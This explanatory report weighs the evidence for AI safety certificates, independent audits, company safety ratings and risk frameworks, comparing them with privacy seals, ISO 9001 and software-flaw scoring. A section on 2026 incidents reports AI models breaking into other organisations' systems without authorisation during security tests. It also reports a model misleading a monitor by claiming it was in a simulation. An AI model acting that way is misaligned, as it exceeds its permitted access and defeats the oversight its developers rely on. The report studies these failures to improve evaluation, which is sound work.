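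TRUSTe's other defence was that it enforced privacy standards. SiteAdvisor mostly tested for other things, and a site could send its users hundreds of emails a week without breaking TRUSTe's rules. That would explain finding no relation between the seal and SiteAdvisor's results, but not why sites with the seal did worse. Edelman was on SiteAdvisor's advisory board, so the choice of test warrants some caution.

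The evidence that the stricter seal worked is weaker than the table suggests. Only three BBBOnLine sites failed, and a few more failures would have erased the seal's advantage. When Edelman looked only at sites with forms or downloads, which have more ways to fail, the BBBOnLine sites appeared to do worse than others, although the difference could have been due to chance. The study does establish that a lax seal can attract the wrong applicants. The stricter scheme also struggled to grow. It had a backlog of applications, issued only 631 certificates and then closed to new applicants.

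Early certificates may be a poor guide to later ones. None of the 28 sites on TRUSTe's list in January 1998 was untrustworthy, but 3.4 per cent of the 1,554 sites on it in January 2006 were. (The table's 5.4 per cent covers only popular sites.) Edelman had no records of how sites behaved in the 1990s, so he judged the early members by their later behaviour, which may account for some of the increase. The increase is still plausible, because TRUSTe's founders included reputable companies that wanted to avoid regulation. AIUC-1 is at a similarly early stage today, so hospitals could infer little from a good safety record among its first few customers about the companies that might hold the certificate in five years.

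AI certificates may do better than TRUSTe's because ISO/IEC 42001 audits don't rely mainly on self-assessment, and a hospital's procurement team can ask for the audit report, while online shoppers saw only a logo. Researchers could test this by attacking a large sample of AI agents and, as Edelman did, comparing those with certificates to those without. They would need permission from the suppliers or from customers already using the agents.

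### What happened to firms with ISO 9001

ISO 9001, for quality management, is more like ISO/IEC 42001 than a privacy seal is, because both ISO standards cover management systems. Levine and Toffel (2010), in *Quality Management and Job Quality*, studied nearly 1,000 Californian companies, matching those that adopted ISO 9001 with similar ones that didn't.

Adopters were far less likely to go out of business. Among the businesses that survived, adopters' sales, jobs and average earnings also grew faster. Their injury rates fell slightly, but the total cost of injuries didn't, perhaps because adopters prevented some minor accidents but not the few expensive ones. If ISO/IEC 42001 worked the same way, it might reduce everyday errors by AI systems and leave the worst failures as likely as before.

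Matching can only account for differences that researchers can observe. A firm might seek a certificate because a large customer has promised it a contract on that condition, in which case the contract would cause the growth. Levine and Toffel therefore offer better evidence that certified firms do well than that certification makes them do well. This may not matter to a buyer. A hospital wants a supplier that will still be in business to maintain its agent, and a certificate could be a useful sign of that even if it did nothing to help the supplier survive.

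The comparison is least useful for safety. ISO 9001 aims at consistent quality for customers, so it unsurprisingly did little to reduce injuries to workers. ISO/IEC 42001 directly addresses AI risks and might do more, but this would be hard to check. Employers have long had to record injuries, but there is no comparable record of the harm done by each company's AI.

### Grading the frameworks themselves

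Raters who work without the companies' permission avoid the conflict of interest found in Gujarat. In December 2025 the nonprofit SaferAI published a study by Stelling and colleagues with the most detailed ratings of frontier safety frameworks. They scored twelve companies on 65 criteria and gave reasons, quotations and suggested improvements for each score. Anthropic scored highest at 34 per cent, Cohere scored lowest at 8 per cent, and the median was 18 per cent.

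They also calculated that a company matching the best company on every criterion would score 54 per cent. To see how this works, suppose company A scores 80 and 20 on two criteria, and company B scores 20 and 60. Their averages are 50 and 40, but a company that matched the higher score on each criterion would score 80 and 60, an average of 70.

| Part of risk management | Median | Best on every criterion |
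|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
| Treating risks | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 75% |

Companies could improve their governance a great deal by copying one another. For example, only Anthropic described in detail an executive responsible for risk, and seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit. Copying would help much less with analysing risks. All twelve scored below 25 per cent on stating how much risk they would tolerate, so there was no good example to follow.

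Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that their scores measure whether a commitment was present, not how good it was, and that what companies write may differ from what they do. xAI's numerical limit on lying is the kind of measurable threshold the scoring favours, but xAI still released a coding model that exceeded it.

The criteria are also partly the raters' own, because they come from a risk management framework published earlier in 2025 by Siméon Campos, who also co-wrote the ratings, and others. A company that managed risk well in some other way could score badly. The framework has some credibility because it draws on practice in aviation and nuclear power, but it is unclear what a well-run airline or power station would score. Without such a comparison, 34 per cent means only that Anthropic's document contained about a third of what SaferAI was looking for, not that the company was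 a third of the way to being safe.

### Why raters disagree

The other prominent rating is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). Its July 2026 edition covers nine companies and 37 indicators in six domains, from safety test results to whistleblower protection. Seven experts read the evidence and graded each company in the domains they knew about. Anthropic again came first, with a C+, ahead of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which both got a C. Mistral came last with an F.

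Anthropic's first place in both rankings is weaker confirmation than it would be if the rankings were fully independent. For its domain on safety frameworks, the institute used SaferAI's indicators and evidence supplied by SaferAI, although its own panel decided the grades.

The two also disagree, and a study of investment ratings helps to explain why. In *Aggregate Confusion*, Florian Berg, Julian Kölbel and Roberto Rigobon (2022) examined six agencies that rate companies on environmental, social and governance performance, and found that they often disagreed about the same company. The researchers attributed 56 per cent of the divergence to measurement (agencies assessed the same attribute differently), 38 per cent to scope (they assessed different attributes) and only 6 per cent to the weights they gave each attribute.

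Suppose rater A gives an AI company 80 for testing and 60 for security, and weights them equally, for a score of 70. Rater B also looks at whistleblowing and gives the company 36.

| Step from A's score to B's | Score | Source of the change |
|---|---|---|
| A's score | 70 | |
| Mark testing at 50, as B does, instead of 80 | 55 | Measurement (15 points) |
| Add whistleblowing, which B marks at 10, with equal weights | 40 | Scope (15 points) |
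| Use B's weights of 40, 20 and 40 per cent | 36 | Weight (4 points) |

A hospital that doesn't care about whistleblowing can ignore the 15 points from scope, but the 15 points from measurement deserve more attention. A and B looked at the same testing, so at least one of them must have misjudged it or used a poor method.

The two AI ratings disagree most obviously about which company came last, because they covered different companies. SaferAI rated only companies with a published framework, so it left out Mistral. The institute chose developers of the most capable models and some regional representatives, so it left out Cohere. Only Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI appear in both ratings.

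Scope can also change which company ranks higher within a single index. xAI got a D for safety frameworks, while the Chinese developer Z.ai, which hasn't published a framework, got a D− that largely reflected Chinese regulation. But Z.ai ranked above xAI overall, helped by a C− for current harms, where xAI got an F. The better choice therefore depends on whether a reader is comparing the companies' frameworks or the harm their products have caused.

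The differences in level are harder to interpret. SaferAI gave Anthropic's framework 34 per cent, while the institute's panel gave it a B−, which most people would consider decent. Anthropic revised the framework between the two ratings, but the raters also used different scales. SaferAI added up marks on fixed criteria, while each of the institute's reviewers decided which indicators mattered most. Because the institute keeps individual grades confidential, outsiders can't tell how much a grade reflects performance on the indicators and how much it reflects the weight reviewers gave them. But anyone who disagrees with one of SaferAI's marks can look up the quotation behind it.

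The same problem affects comparisons over time. OpenAI fell from a C+ to a C between the winter and summer editions. During those months, the Future of Life Institute added indicators on military work and serious incidents, and a new reviewer joined the panel. The lower grade may reflect worse conduct by OpenAI or these changes to the index.

A rater can be independent of companies and still not be neutral. The institute campaigns on AI policy, and its indicators include whether companies answered its survey and whether they endorsed a 2025 statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe. Five of the nine companies answered the survey. The institute had to assume that companies' official reports were truthful, and it couldn't assess how well companies protected their model weights because they rarely disclose this.

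### Evaluators inside the companies

Outside raters can notice what a company has left out, as the Midas Project did with OpenAI's missing risk tiers, but they can't see what the company keeps private. In late 2026 two developers gave evaluators inside access. Anthropic announced its arrangement in October, in *An update on independent evaluators*, and compared the evaluators to the examiners regulators station inside large banks. OpenAI announced its own in November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

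| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators | Six METR staff | METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire |
| Who invited them | Anthropic | OpenAI |
| What they can examine | Much of what an employee can | Whatever falls within an agreed scope |
| Control over reports | Anthropic can require narrow redactions but has no veto | OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays |

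METR's first findings suggest that an invited evaluator can still be critical. In November it estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and said that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration. An auditor in Gujarat who depended on the factory for next year's fee would probably not have criticized it this way.

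But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that the evidence could help other developers move faster. That may well be true, but the redaction means readers have to take METR's word for the estimate. Even a short redaction can remove what an outsider would need to check the conclusion.

Money is a smaller problem here than in ordinary auditing, at least for METR, which has historically not charged AI companies for its evaluations, though it has accepted free use of their models. Access may create a less obvious conflict of interest, because an evaluator whose reputation and research depend on seeing inside a company has a reason to avoid being shut out. The comparison with bank examiners also fails here, because a bank can't choose its examiners or dismiss them.

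*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that a White House body called the SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. If developers can choose their own auditors, the rule would recreate the arrangement that failed in Gujarat, though the auditors would be better qualified.

Three proposals in Congress would go further by giving a new federal regulator the power to block dangerous models. The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside companies to test models, while the MONITOR and FRONTIER Acts would rely on independent verification organisations. Under the SAFE AI Act, companies couldn't choose a lenient evaluator, but the government would need enough skilled staff. Most of the act's measures also wouldn't take effect for 18 months, which Hashim and colleagues note is a long time at the current pace of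 AI.

### Five conditions for independent validation

These cases suggest five things to ask about any certificate, audit or score.

1. **Who appoints the checker?** It should be someone other than the organisation under examination. Gujarat already limited how long an auditor could stay with a factory, but that didn't stop factories from choosing another lenient one.
2. **Who pays, and is it enough?** The fee shouldn't depend on the result, and it has to cover the work. An AI audit that costs less than the staff time it should take is suspicious, whoever pays for it.
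3. **What does the checker inspect?** A score for a document is evidence about the document. To learn whether an agent leaks patients' records, somebody has to attack it as the hospital will use it.
4. **Does anyone recheck the results?** Rechecks can be few if the penalty is large. At Gujarat's rate of one in five, lying stops paying once getting caught costs more than five times what the lie saves.
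5. **Who learns about failures?** TRUSTe received 3,416 complaints in about three years and decided that none of them required a member to change anything. According to Edelman, it had revoked only two certificates in a decade. A buyer who sees only successes can't tell a strict scheme from a lax one.

The evidence for these conditions is uneven. The Gujarat experiment tested the first, second and fourth together, so nobody knows whether two of them would be enough. It didn't test publishing failures, because the auditors reported to a regulator with the power to close a factory. Publication matters more for AI certificates, because customers may be the only people who can respond to a failure.

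Buyers could meet all five conditions without waiting for a law. Suppose 100 hospitals use 20 different AI agents between them and set up a fund to test them. The fund assigns each agent at random to one of several qualified testers and pays a flat $30,000 per test. A second tester repeats the attacks on four of the agents, chosen at random and without warning. The tests cost $720,000 in total, or $7,200 per hospital, and every hospital sees all the results, including the failures. Suppliers might refuse, but they would find it hard to refuse 100 customers at once. The hospitals would need to repeat the tests after major updates, since the model an agent runs on may change within months.

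This approach would be harder to apply to frontier developers. Random assignment needs a pool of evaluators who could each do the job, and METR already works inside two of the three highest-rated companies. Until more organisations have the necessary skills and access, whoever appoints the evaluators will have few to choose from.

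## Whether frameworks predict what goes wrong

A hospital could follow a framework exactly, have an independent tester confirm that it did, and still be guarding against the wrong dangers. A framework's predictive value depends on its reliability, coverage and discrimination. It is reliable if two assessors using it give the same system the same rating. It has good coverage if it lists the harms that later occur, and it discriminates well if the systems rated as risky fail more often than the rest.

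Much of the best evidence comes from computer security, where organisations have scored software flaws for years and can check which ones attackers later used.

### Whether two assessors agree

Many security teams use the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) to rank flaws because they usually find more than they can fix. An assessor answers eight questions about a flaw, such as whether an attacker would need to log in first, and a formula turns the answers into a severity score from 0 to 10.

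Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues (2023), in *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies*, asked 196 people who use CVSS to score some common types of flaw. One of the eight questions in CVSS is whether a flaw in one component could affect others beyond it. Participants split about 60 to 40 on each flaw chosen to test this question. At that rate, two assessors picked at random would agree about 52 per cent of the time, barely more than the 50 per cent expected if each had tossed a coin.

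Nine months later, 59 of the participants scored the same flaws again, and 68 per cent of them changed at least one of their four severity ratings. If changes were independent, that means about one rating in four changed. Years of experience with CVSS made no difference to accuracy, but knowing the official guidance did, and 30 per cent of participants had never read it.

The percentage of ratings that match can make assessors look more consistent than they are. Suppose two assessors each rate 90 of 100 AI systems as low risk. If each picked those 90 at random, they would agree on about 82 of the 100 systems. If they actually agree on 85, that is only 3 more than chance, out of a possible 18. The kappa statistic is this fraction, 3/18 or about 0.17, where 0 is the agreement expected from chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

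In two studies of AI incidents, coders agreed more on some categories than on others. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026) sorts organisations' responses to incidents into 32 subcategories. Its two annotators' agreement, measured by kappa, was between 0.61 and 0.80 overall, which is conventionally considered substantial, but only 0.17 for one subcategory, protections against conflicts of interest. In *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 incidents involving children, more than one person coded 150 of the incidents. They agreed acceptably on the harm, but only moderately on how the system had failed. This is a problem for prevention, because a company has to know how a system failed before it can fix it.

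*Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready* (2024) tested a taxonomy for AI security incidents by having three coders label five incidents. On average, they shared 71 per cent of the labels that any of them had used. They disagreed most over harm, probably because two of them had much less background in classifying it than the third. All three had helped to design the taxonomy, so newcomers would probably agree less.

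Some disagreement about AI incidents starts before anyone categorizes them. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) points out that some definitions of an incident include harm that could have happened but didn't, while others exclude it. Two databases could therefore track the same events and report very different numbers of incidents.

Reliability isn't enough by itself. Two assessors who call every system high risk agree perfectly and tell nobody anything.

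### Why coverage alone misleads

A framework can achieve perfect coverage by listing everything. The MIT AI Risk Repository contains over 1,700 coded risks, so almost any harm an AI system causes will resemble one of them. This makes the repository useful for checking whether a shorter list has left something out, but a hospital that can afford to guard against only ten risks would still have to choose which ten.

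Some researchers build lists from incidents, which at least ties each harm to real events. In *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025) tried to fit 499 reported incidents into harms from earlier taxonomies. They ended up with 41 harms, of which only one, "overburdening ecosystems", was missing from the earlier work they reviewed. In one example of this harm, several magazines closed their online submissions because AI-generated stories had overwhelmed the editors.

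The earlier taxonomies therefore had excellent coverage when combined, but coverage does not measure how common each harm is. People used AI maliciously in 198 of the 499 incidents, often to make deepfakes, while safety guardrails failed in only 13. A company that gave every entry on the list equal attention would spend too much of its money on rare harms.

The pattern of harm can also change with the technology. Li and colleagues found that most incidents hurt people who hadn't used the AI system, such as the subject of a deepfake. An earlier study of 639 incidents involving all kinds of AI found that the vast majority hurt the person using the system. Li and colleagues attribute the difference to generative AI, though some of it may come from different methods, since the earlier study used language models to classify the incidents. If Li and colleagues are right, a framework that fitted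 the older incidents well would have been wrong about whom most of the newer ones hurt.

MITRE's list of chatbot risks, LILAC, is a smaller example. For *Emerging Risks and Mitigations for Public Chatbots*, Stanley and Lettie (2024) found 135 incidents through a keyword search and kept the 52 in which something a chatbot generated had caused harm or could have done so. They grouped these 52 into ten categories, including false information, leaks of sensitive data and commitments that the chatbot's owner never intended to make. In the MIT repository, LILAC is described as based on all 135 incidents.

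LILAC covers all 52 of its own incidents because its categories came from them. A fairer test would be to count how many incidents reported after June 2024, when Stanley and Lettie searched the database, fit those categories. Even then, the result would depend on what people report. Li and colleagues warn that people may overreport sensational harms such as deepfakes, and that incident databases tend to miss harms that build up slowly, such as the loss of critical thinking skills.

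### Whether risky systems fail more often

Suppose a regulator reviews 200 AI systems, of which 20 later cause harm. Assessors using framework A flag 100 systems as risky, including 18 of the 20, while those using framework B flag only 30, including 12 of the 20. Flagging every system would catch all 20, but would also flag the 180 that cause no harm.

| | A | B | Everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systems flagged | 100 | 30 | 200 |
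| Harmful systems among them | 18 | 12 | 20 |
| Share of harmful systems caught | 90% | 60% | 100% |
| Share of flags that were right | 18% | 40% | 10% |
| Share of harmless systems flagged | 46% | 10% | 100% |
| Likelihood ratio | 2 | 6 | 1 |

The likelihood ratio is the share of harmful systems flagged divided by the share of harmless ones flagged. It measures how much a flag should change our estimate that a system is harmful. Before the review, the odds that a given system was harmful were 1 to 9. A flag from B multiplies these odds by 6, making them 6 to 9, or a 40 per cent chance. A flag from A only doubles them. Flagging every system would catch all the harmful ones but leave the odds unchanged.

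B gives more information per flag, but A may still be the better choice. Using A means examining 70 more systems to find 6 more harmful ones. At $10,000 per examination, that costs an extra $700,000. If examining a harmful system always prevents the harm, A is worth the expense when each harm would cost more than about $117,000. A medical regulator might well prefer A, while a company worried about embarrassing chatbot replies might prefer B.

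The choice between A and B also depends on how many systems the regulator can examine. If it has staff for only 30, B's list includes 12 harmful ones, while 30 picked at random from A's list would include about five. But A is safer for deciding which systems need no examination, because only 2 of the 100 it leaves unflagged cause harm, compared with 8 of B's 170.

The example assumes that nobody acts on the flags. In practice, a company would try to fix a flagged system. If the fixes worked, flagged systems would have no more accidents than the others, and a good framework could look useless. To avoid this, an evaluator could attack the systems after the assessors have rated them but before anyone repairs them.

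### Predicting attacks on software

CVSS measures how severe a flaw is, and its publisher says it shouldn't be used to measure risk. But 59 per cent of the users in Wunder and colleagues' survey said they used it to decide which flaws to fix first. For that purpose, they also need to know which flaws attackers are likely to exploit.

Jacobs, Romanosky and colleagues (2019) created the *Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS)*, which first estimated the probability that attackers would exploit a flaw within a year of its disclosure. Security teams found a year too long because they mostly plan one round of repairs at a time. Later versions therefore predict exploitation over the next 30 days.

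In *Enhancing Vulnerability Prioritization*, Jacobs, Romanosky and colleagues (2023) tested the third version against CVSS. They trained it on data up to the end of October 2022 and used it to score about 192,000 published flaws as of 1 December. They then checked which ones attackers tried to exploit over the next 30 days.

| Rule for choosing what to fix | Share of all flaws to fix | Share of exploited flaws caught |
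|---|---|---|
| CVSS score of 7 or more | 58.1% | 82.1% |
| CVSS score of 9.1 or more | About 15% | 33.5% |
| EPSS probability of 8.8% or more | 7.3% | 82% |
| On the US government's list of exploited flaws | 0.5% | 5.9% |

A team that fixed 58.1 per cent of flaws at random would expect to catch 58.1 per cent of the exploited ones, so the first CVSS rule caught about 1.4 times as many as chance, while EPSS caught about 11 times as many. The government's list works like a more extreme version of framework B. More than half of the flaws on it were exploited that month, but a team that fixed only those flaws would have missed 94 per cent of the exploited ones.

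EPSS probabilities were also well calibrated, meaning that about 20 per cent of the flaws given a 20 per cent chance of exploitation, for example, were exploited. Jacobs and colleagues measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared gap between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the flaw was exploited, 0 if not). EPSS scored 0.016, where 0 is perfect. The score is low partly because exploitation is rare. Giving every flaw a 4 per cent chance would have scored about 0.04.

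The people who built EPSS also ran this test, and their sensors could detect only attacks they had been programmed to recognise. EPSS also doesn't estimate how much damage an attack would do, as *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (2025) notes, so it can't replace CVSS. Its 1,477 variables include the answers to the CVSS questions, so those questions seem to be useful even though the severity score is a poor guide to what attackers will do.

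### How a risk matrix can reverse the order

Many organisations combine severity and likelihood in a risk matrix, a grid with one on each axis and a rating in each square. Louis Anthony Cox showed in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008) that these matrices can rank risks in the wrong order.

A simple risk matrix might split likelihood at 50 per cent and damage at $500,000. A risk above both thresholds is rated high, a risk above only one is rated medium, and a risk below both is rated low.

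| Chance of harm | Damage | Expected loss | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | $100,000 | $65,000 | Medium |
| 40% | $350,000 | $140,000 | Low |
| 10% | $650,000 | $65,000 | Medium |

A company that addressed risks in order of their ratings would deal with both $65,000 risks before the $140,000 one. Choosing at random would be better because it would sometimes put the largest risk first.

Cox found that matrices can rank risks badly when likely harms tend to be mild and severe harms tend to be unlikely. AI risks often follow that pattern. A customer service chatbot may give wrong answers every day with little harm, while very few systems will contribute to a disaster. Finer bands reduce the errors but can't remove them, because a matrix treats every risk within a band as the same size. A company that has figures for likelihood and severity can avoid the problem by multiplying them. Many companies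 don't have those figures, and a coloured grid can make their guesses look like measurements.

### Checking the OWASP list against incidents

A study like the one on EPSS would be hard to do for AI. Jacobs and colleagues had 6.4 million records of attempted exploitation and a list of all the published flaws that nobody was seen to exploit. AI incident databases record failures but not the systems that worked. Chatbots could be involved in 60 of 80 incidents and still be no riskier than other AI if they made up 90 per cent of the systems in use.

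The nearest equivalent is a study of OWASP's list of weaknesses in language model applications. In *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)*, Lambros and Wilson (2026) compared two rankings of 20 candidate risks, one from a survey of about 29 practitioners and the other from 6,639 incident records. Three language models sorted the records by risk, and Lambros and Wilson applied a statistical correction for the models' mistakes.

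The rankings agreed only weakly, with a kappa of 0.20. The 90 per cent interval ran from −0.16 to 0.57, so the rankings might agree no better than chance.

| Risk | Rank by experts | Rank by incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 1 | 12 |
| Persistent memory poisoning | 4 | 16 |
| Misinformation | 13 | 2 |

Persistent memory poisoning means planting false information in what an AI agent remembers between tasks. Lambros and Wilson think it is too new to have produced many public incidents. They suggest that prompt injection ranks low in incidents because companies know about it and defend against it. If so, the experts may have been right to put it first, and their warnings may have helped prevent incidents. But the same explanation could excuse any failed prediction, so it needs separate evidence, such as tests of what happens when a company switches its defences off.

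The incident ranking also has problems. People who checked the language models' labels found them right 93 per cent of the time for some categories but only 13 per cent for another. Some categories overlap, so a deepfake video that spreads political lies could count as misinformation, as deliberate abuse of AI, or as an attack that gets past a filter by using video. The ranking counts incidents without weighing how serious they were, whereas the practitioners scored importance.

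Lambros and Wilson nevertheless call the expert ranking "robust", but they showed only that none of the four language models they tested sorted a sample of the incidents well enough to change the incident ranking. That is little evidence about whether the experts were right. Both lead the OWASP list, so they deserve credit for publishing the weak agreement so prominently.

### Frontier safety frameworks and the 2026 break-ins

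In 2026, several AI models entered other organisations' computer systems without permission during security tests. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July. Anthropic disclosed three incidents at the end of that month and later found a fourth. Nobody had asked the models to attack those organisations, so the incidents look like small examples of loss of control and are a natural test of frontier safety frameworks.

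METR recorded which dangers each company's framework covered in December 2025, before any of these incidents became public.

| Closest danger in the framework | Companies |
|---|---|
| Loss of control | Naver, xAI |
| Misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developers didn't intend) | Google DeepMind |
| Self-replication or advanced autonomy | Magic, Microsoft |
| None of these | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Meta, NVIDIA, OpenAI |

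Two of the twelve frameworks had listed the danger by a strict count, and five had by a generous one. Neither group includes the frameworks from Anthropic or OpenAI, whose models were involved.

Both companies listed cyberattacks, and their tests for dangerous cyber skills targeted the right ability, so someone could reasonably count this as a success. But METR describes this category as models helping malicious people carry out attacks, and no malicious person was involved in these incidents. Two assessors could easily disagree about whether the frameworks had covered them, which shows how much a coverage test depends on reliability.

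The table also leaves out later changes to the frameworks. OpenAI's second framework listed loss of control two months before the attack on Hugging Face. Meta's newer framework covers it too. Anthropic's policy has changed several times since the version in the table, although that version was still in force in January 2026, when the earliest of the company's four incidents took place.

A company can name a danger in its framework and still fail to notice it coming. OpenAI had named loss of control, but its risk assessments mostly left out models it hadn't released. Stelling and colleagues found that measures against loss of control were "vastly underdeveloped" across the industry, and that most companies described research they hoped to do. They also scored most companies close to zero on commitments to look for previously unknown risks. Without such a commitment, a framework covers only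 the dangers its writers have already thought of.

Anthropic's own account is the best evidence on discrimination. Anthropic said its checks before release hadn't warned it of misbehaviour this severe. It had seen and published milder versions of the same behaviour in earlier models, so it doesn't regard the incidents as a new kind of problem.

The difficulty was partly that the behaviour was rare and partly that, before the incidents, Anthropic had never tested the kind of situation in which it was common. Anthropic's first review covered 141,006 test runs in which a model could have reached the internet, and found three incidents across six runs, or about one run in 23,500. But when Anthropic later recreated one of the situations in a simulation, the model involved, Claude Mythos 5, took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time. Two newer models did the same about 30 per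 cent of the time.

Anthropic has now added such tests to its pre-release checks. The tests will cover the 2026 incidents because people wrote them after those incidents happened, just as LILAC was written after the 52 incidents it covers. Anthropic accepts that other gaps probably remain.

It also believes the four incidents wouldn't have happened if its testing partner had cut the models off from the internet, as intended. A separate case suggests this wouldn't always be enough. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access for a test, and the model still took actions that nobody had authorised.

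### Can anyone score predictions of catastrophe?

All these methods rely on counting failures, but frontier safety frameworks mainly address events that have never happened. Stelling and colleagues point out that aviation and similar industries became safer by learning from accidents. There may be no chance to learn from an AI accident that is irreversible or affects the whole world.

Ten years without a catastrophe would barely help us choose between two frameworks, even if one implied a 1 per cent chance of catastrophe each year and the other 0.1 per cent. The chance of such a decade is 90 per cent under the first and 99 per cent under the second, so it would favour the second by a factor of only 1.1.

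Defenders of scoring can reply that catastrophes usually require several failures, and that people can observe and forecast many of these separately. To escape human control, for example, a model might have to attempt something forbidden, get out of its test environment and avoid the monitoring. Each step is more common than the whole sequence, and the incidents of 2026 included some of them.

Before each release, a company could publish a forecast, such as a 20 per cent chance that outside testers will get past its safeguards within 40 hours. Its Brier score, where lower is better, would be 0.64 (the square of 0.8) if they succeeded and 0.04 if they failed. Someone who always said 50 per cent would score 0.25. After a few dozen releases, outsiders could see whether the company's forecasts were better than that, without waiting for a catastrophe.

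This reply works well for the individual steps, but near misses are informative only if they share causes with the catastrophe. ISO 9001's record on injuries suggests that success against small accidents may not carry over to large ones. Anthropic found that its models in the 2026 incidents had stuck to their assigned tasks and had not tried to hide what they did. A model that was deliberately working against its developers might behave quite differently, so forecasts based on those incidents might not apply to it.

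People also have to notice near misses before they can count them. Anthropic tested some new monitors on its incidents and found that they would have missed the one involving Mythos 5. The model had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation, which led the monitor to conclude that no real harm was taking place. If more capable models are better at misleading monitors, the number of recorded near misses could fall even if the danger is increasing.

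Databases would need consistent rules for near misses too. CSET's harm taxonomy for the AI Incident Database separates near misses from actual harm, but *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024) describes differences between annotators as a continuing challenge.

### Tests that start before the failures

The strongest evidence that a framework predicts failures would come from a prospective test, in which assessors record their ratings before any of the systems fail. No AI framework appears to have passed one. Lambros and Wilson studied incidents that had already happened. LILAC and the taxonomy by Li and colleagues each describe the incidents they were built from. Anthropic introduced its new tests after the behaviour they are meant to detect had occurred.

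EPSS shows that such testing is possible where data are plentiful. The 2023 study used past records, but its model's December predictions relied on no data from after October. EPSS also publishes new scores every day, so anyone can save them and check them a month later.

An AI version could follow the example of the 200 systems. Two assessors would rate each system independently, and a third party would keep the ratings sealed for a year while recording failures among both flagged and unflagged systems. One round might not be enough to measure a framework's accuracy well. If B flagged 12 of 20 harmful systems, its true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 36 to 81 per cent, so the evaluators would need more systems or more years.

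OWASP's list would be easier to test than most, because it ranks specific weaknesses that attackers often exploit. Past incidents make up a quarter of the weight in the 2026 edition's ranking, so they can't be used to test it independently. Researchers could instead compare the ranking with incidents reported since OWASP published it in August 2026.

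## How to choose between competing frameworks

A company that wants to deploy an AI agent next month can't wait a year for someone to test the frameworks, so it has to choose on thin evidence. Several published tools can help it find a framework that suits its needs, but they are much less useful for judging whether a framework works.

### What existing selection tools leave out

*A Matrix for Selecting Responsible AI Frameworks* (Narayanan and Schoeberl, 2023), a CSET paper, sorts about 40 process guides by their intended users and their focus. The users are either the team that builds and runs an AI system or the managers who oversee it. The focus is the parts of a system, the stages of its life, or qualities such as fairness. For example, a data scientist who needs to document a dataset can look under guides for developers that cover parts and stages, and find Datasheets for Datasets.

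The matrix helps readers find a guide aimed at the right person, but it doesn't assess whether any of the guides work. Narayanan and Schoeberl also left out laws, advice on buying AI, and standards (many of which cost money to read) from bodies such as ISO. The matrix dates from June 2023, six months before ISO/IEC 42001 came out.

The Cloud Security Alliance's *How to Choose the Right AI Standard* (2026) fills some of these gaps with seven questions. They cover where a firm sells, its role in the AI supply chain, how risky its uses of AI are, whether customers want a certificate, how mature its governance is, what data it handles, and whether it builds or buys its AI. Because all seven are about the firm, the answers would lead the same firms to ISO/IEC 42001 even if research showed that the standard had no effect on safety.

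*A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks*, by Jide Alaga, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung of GovAI, came closer to requiring evidence of results. Graders give a frontier safety framework a mark from A to F on each of seven criteria, which cover whether the framework would keep risks acceptable, whether the company is likely to follow it, and whether outsiders can check. The criteria are divided into 21 indicators, such as whether experiments or case studies support the framework's reasoning and whether third parties audit how the company carries it out. A company can't earn a high mark for credibility just by doing what its rivals do, because the criterion concerns whether the measures would work.

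Alaga and colleagues accept that scientific evidence about such new documents often won't exist yet, so graders will have to rely heavily on their own judgement. The rubric is for judging AI developers' own policies, so a retailer or a hospital can use it to compare developers, but not to choose a framework for itself.

Doctors have more experience with this problem because they have long had to choose between competing clinical guidelines. Many appraisers use the AGREE Next Steps Consortium's *Appraisal of Guidelines for Research & Evaluation II Instrument* (2009), known as AGREE II, to rate a guideline from 1 to 7 on each of 23 items in six domains. The items include whether the guideline's authors searched for evidence systematically, linked each recommendation to that evidence, had outside experts review the text, and planned for updates. Two more cover funders' influence and the authors'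 competing interests.

Appraisers turn their ratings into a percentage for each domain. In the manual's example, four people rate three items and give a total of 53 points. The lowest possible total is 12 and the highest is 84, so the score is (53 − 12)/(84 − 12), or 57 per cent. This middling score obscures a disagreement, because two of the appraisers gave the guideline 17 and 19 points out of 21 while the others gave it 9 and 8. A firm that averages its staff's opinions of an AI framework could obscure a similar split.

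AGREE II measures how carefully people wrote a guideline, not whether its advice is right. For *Rigorous Development does not Ensure that Guidelines are Acceptable to a Panel*, Nuckols, Lim and colleagues examined 73 documents because California needed a guideline for treating injured workers. They kept the five that met basic standards of quality, all of which scored between 81 and 88 per cent for rigour on the original version of AGREE. Eleven experienced practitioners then judged each guideline's advice. They considered it valid for between 6 and 50 per cent of the topics covered, and the guideline with the lowest figure had scored 83 per cent for rigour.

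The practitioners could have been wrong, since they relied on their own knowledge and didn't do a new review of the research. But *Assessment of the quality of recommendations from 161 clinical practice guidelines* explains that data like these led to a companion tool, AGREE-REX, for judging the recommendations themselves. Someone choosing an AI framework should likewise keep separate records of how the framework was written and of any evidence that it works.

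### A procedure

1. **List what the law and existing contracts require, with dates.** The firm has to meet these duties whatever else it chooses, so it needn't compare them with anything.
2. **Drop frameworks written for another decision or another user.** A developer's policy on biological weapons won't help a firm decide which of its records an agent may read.
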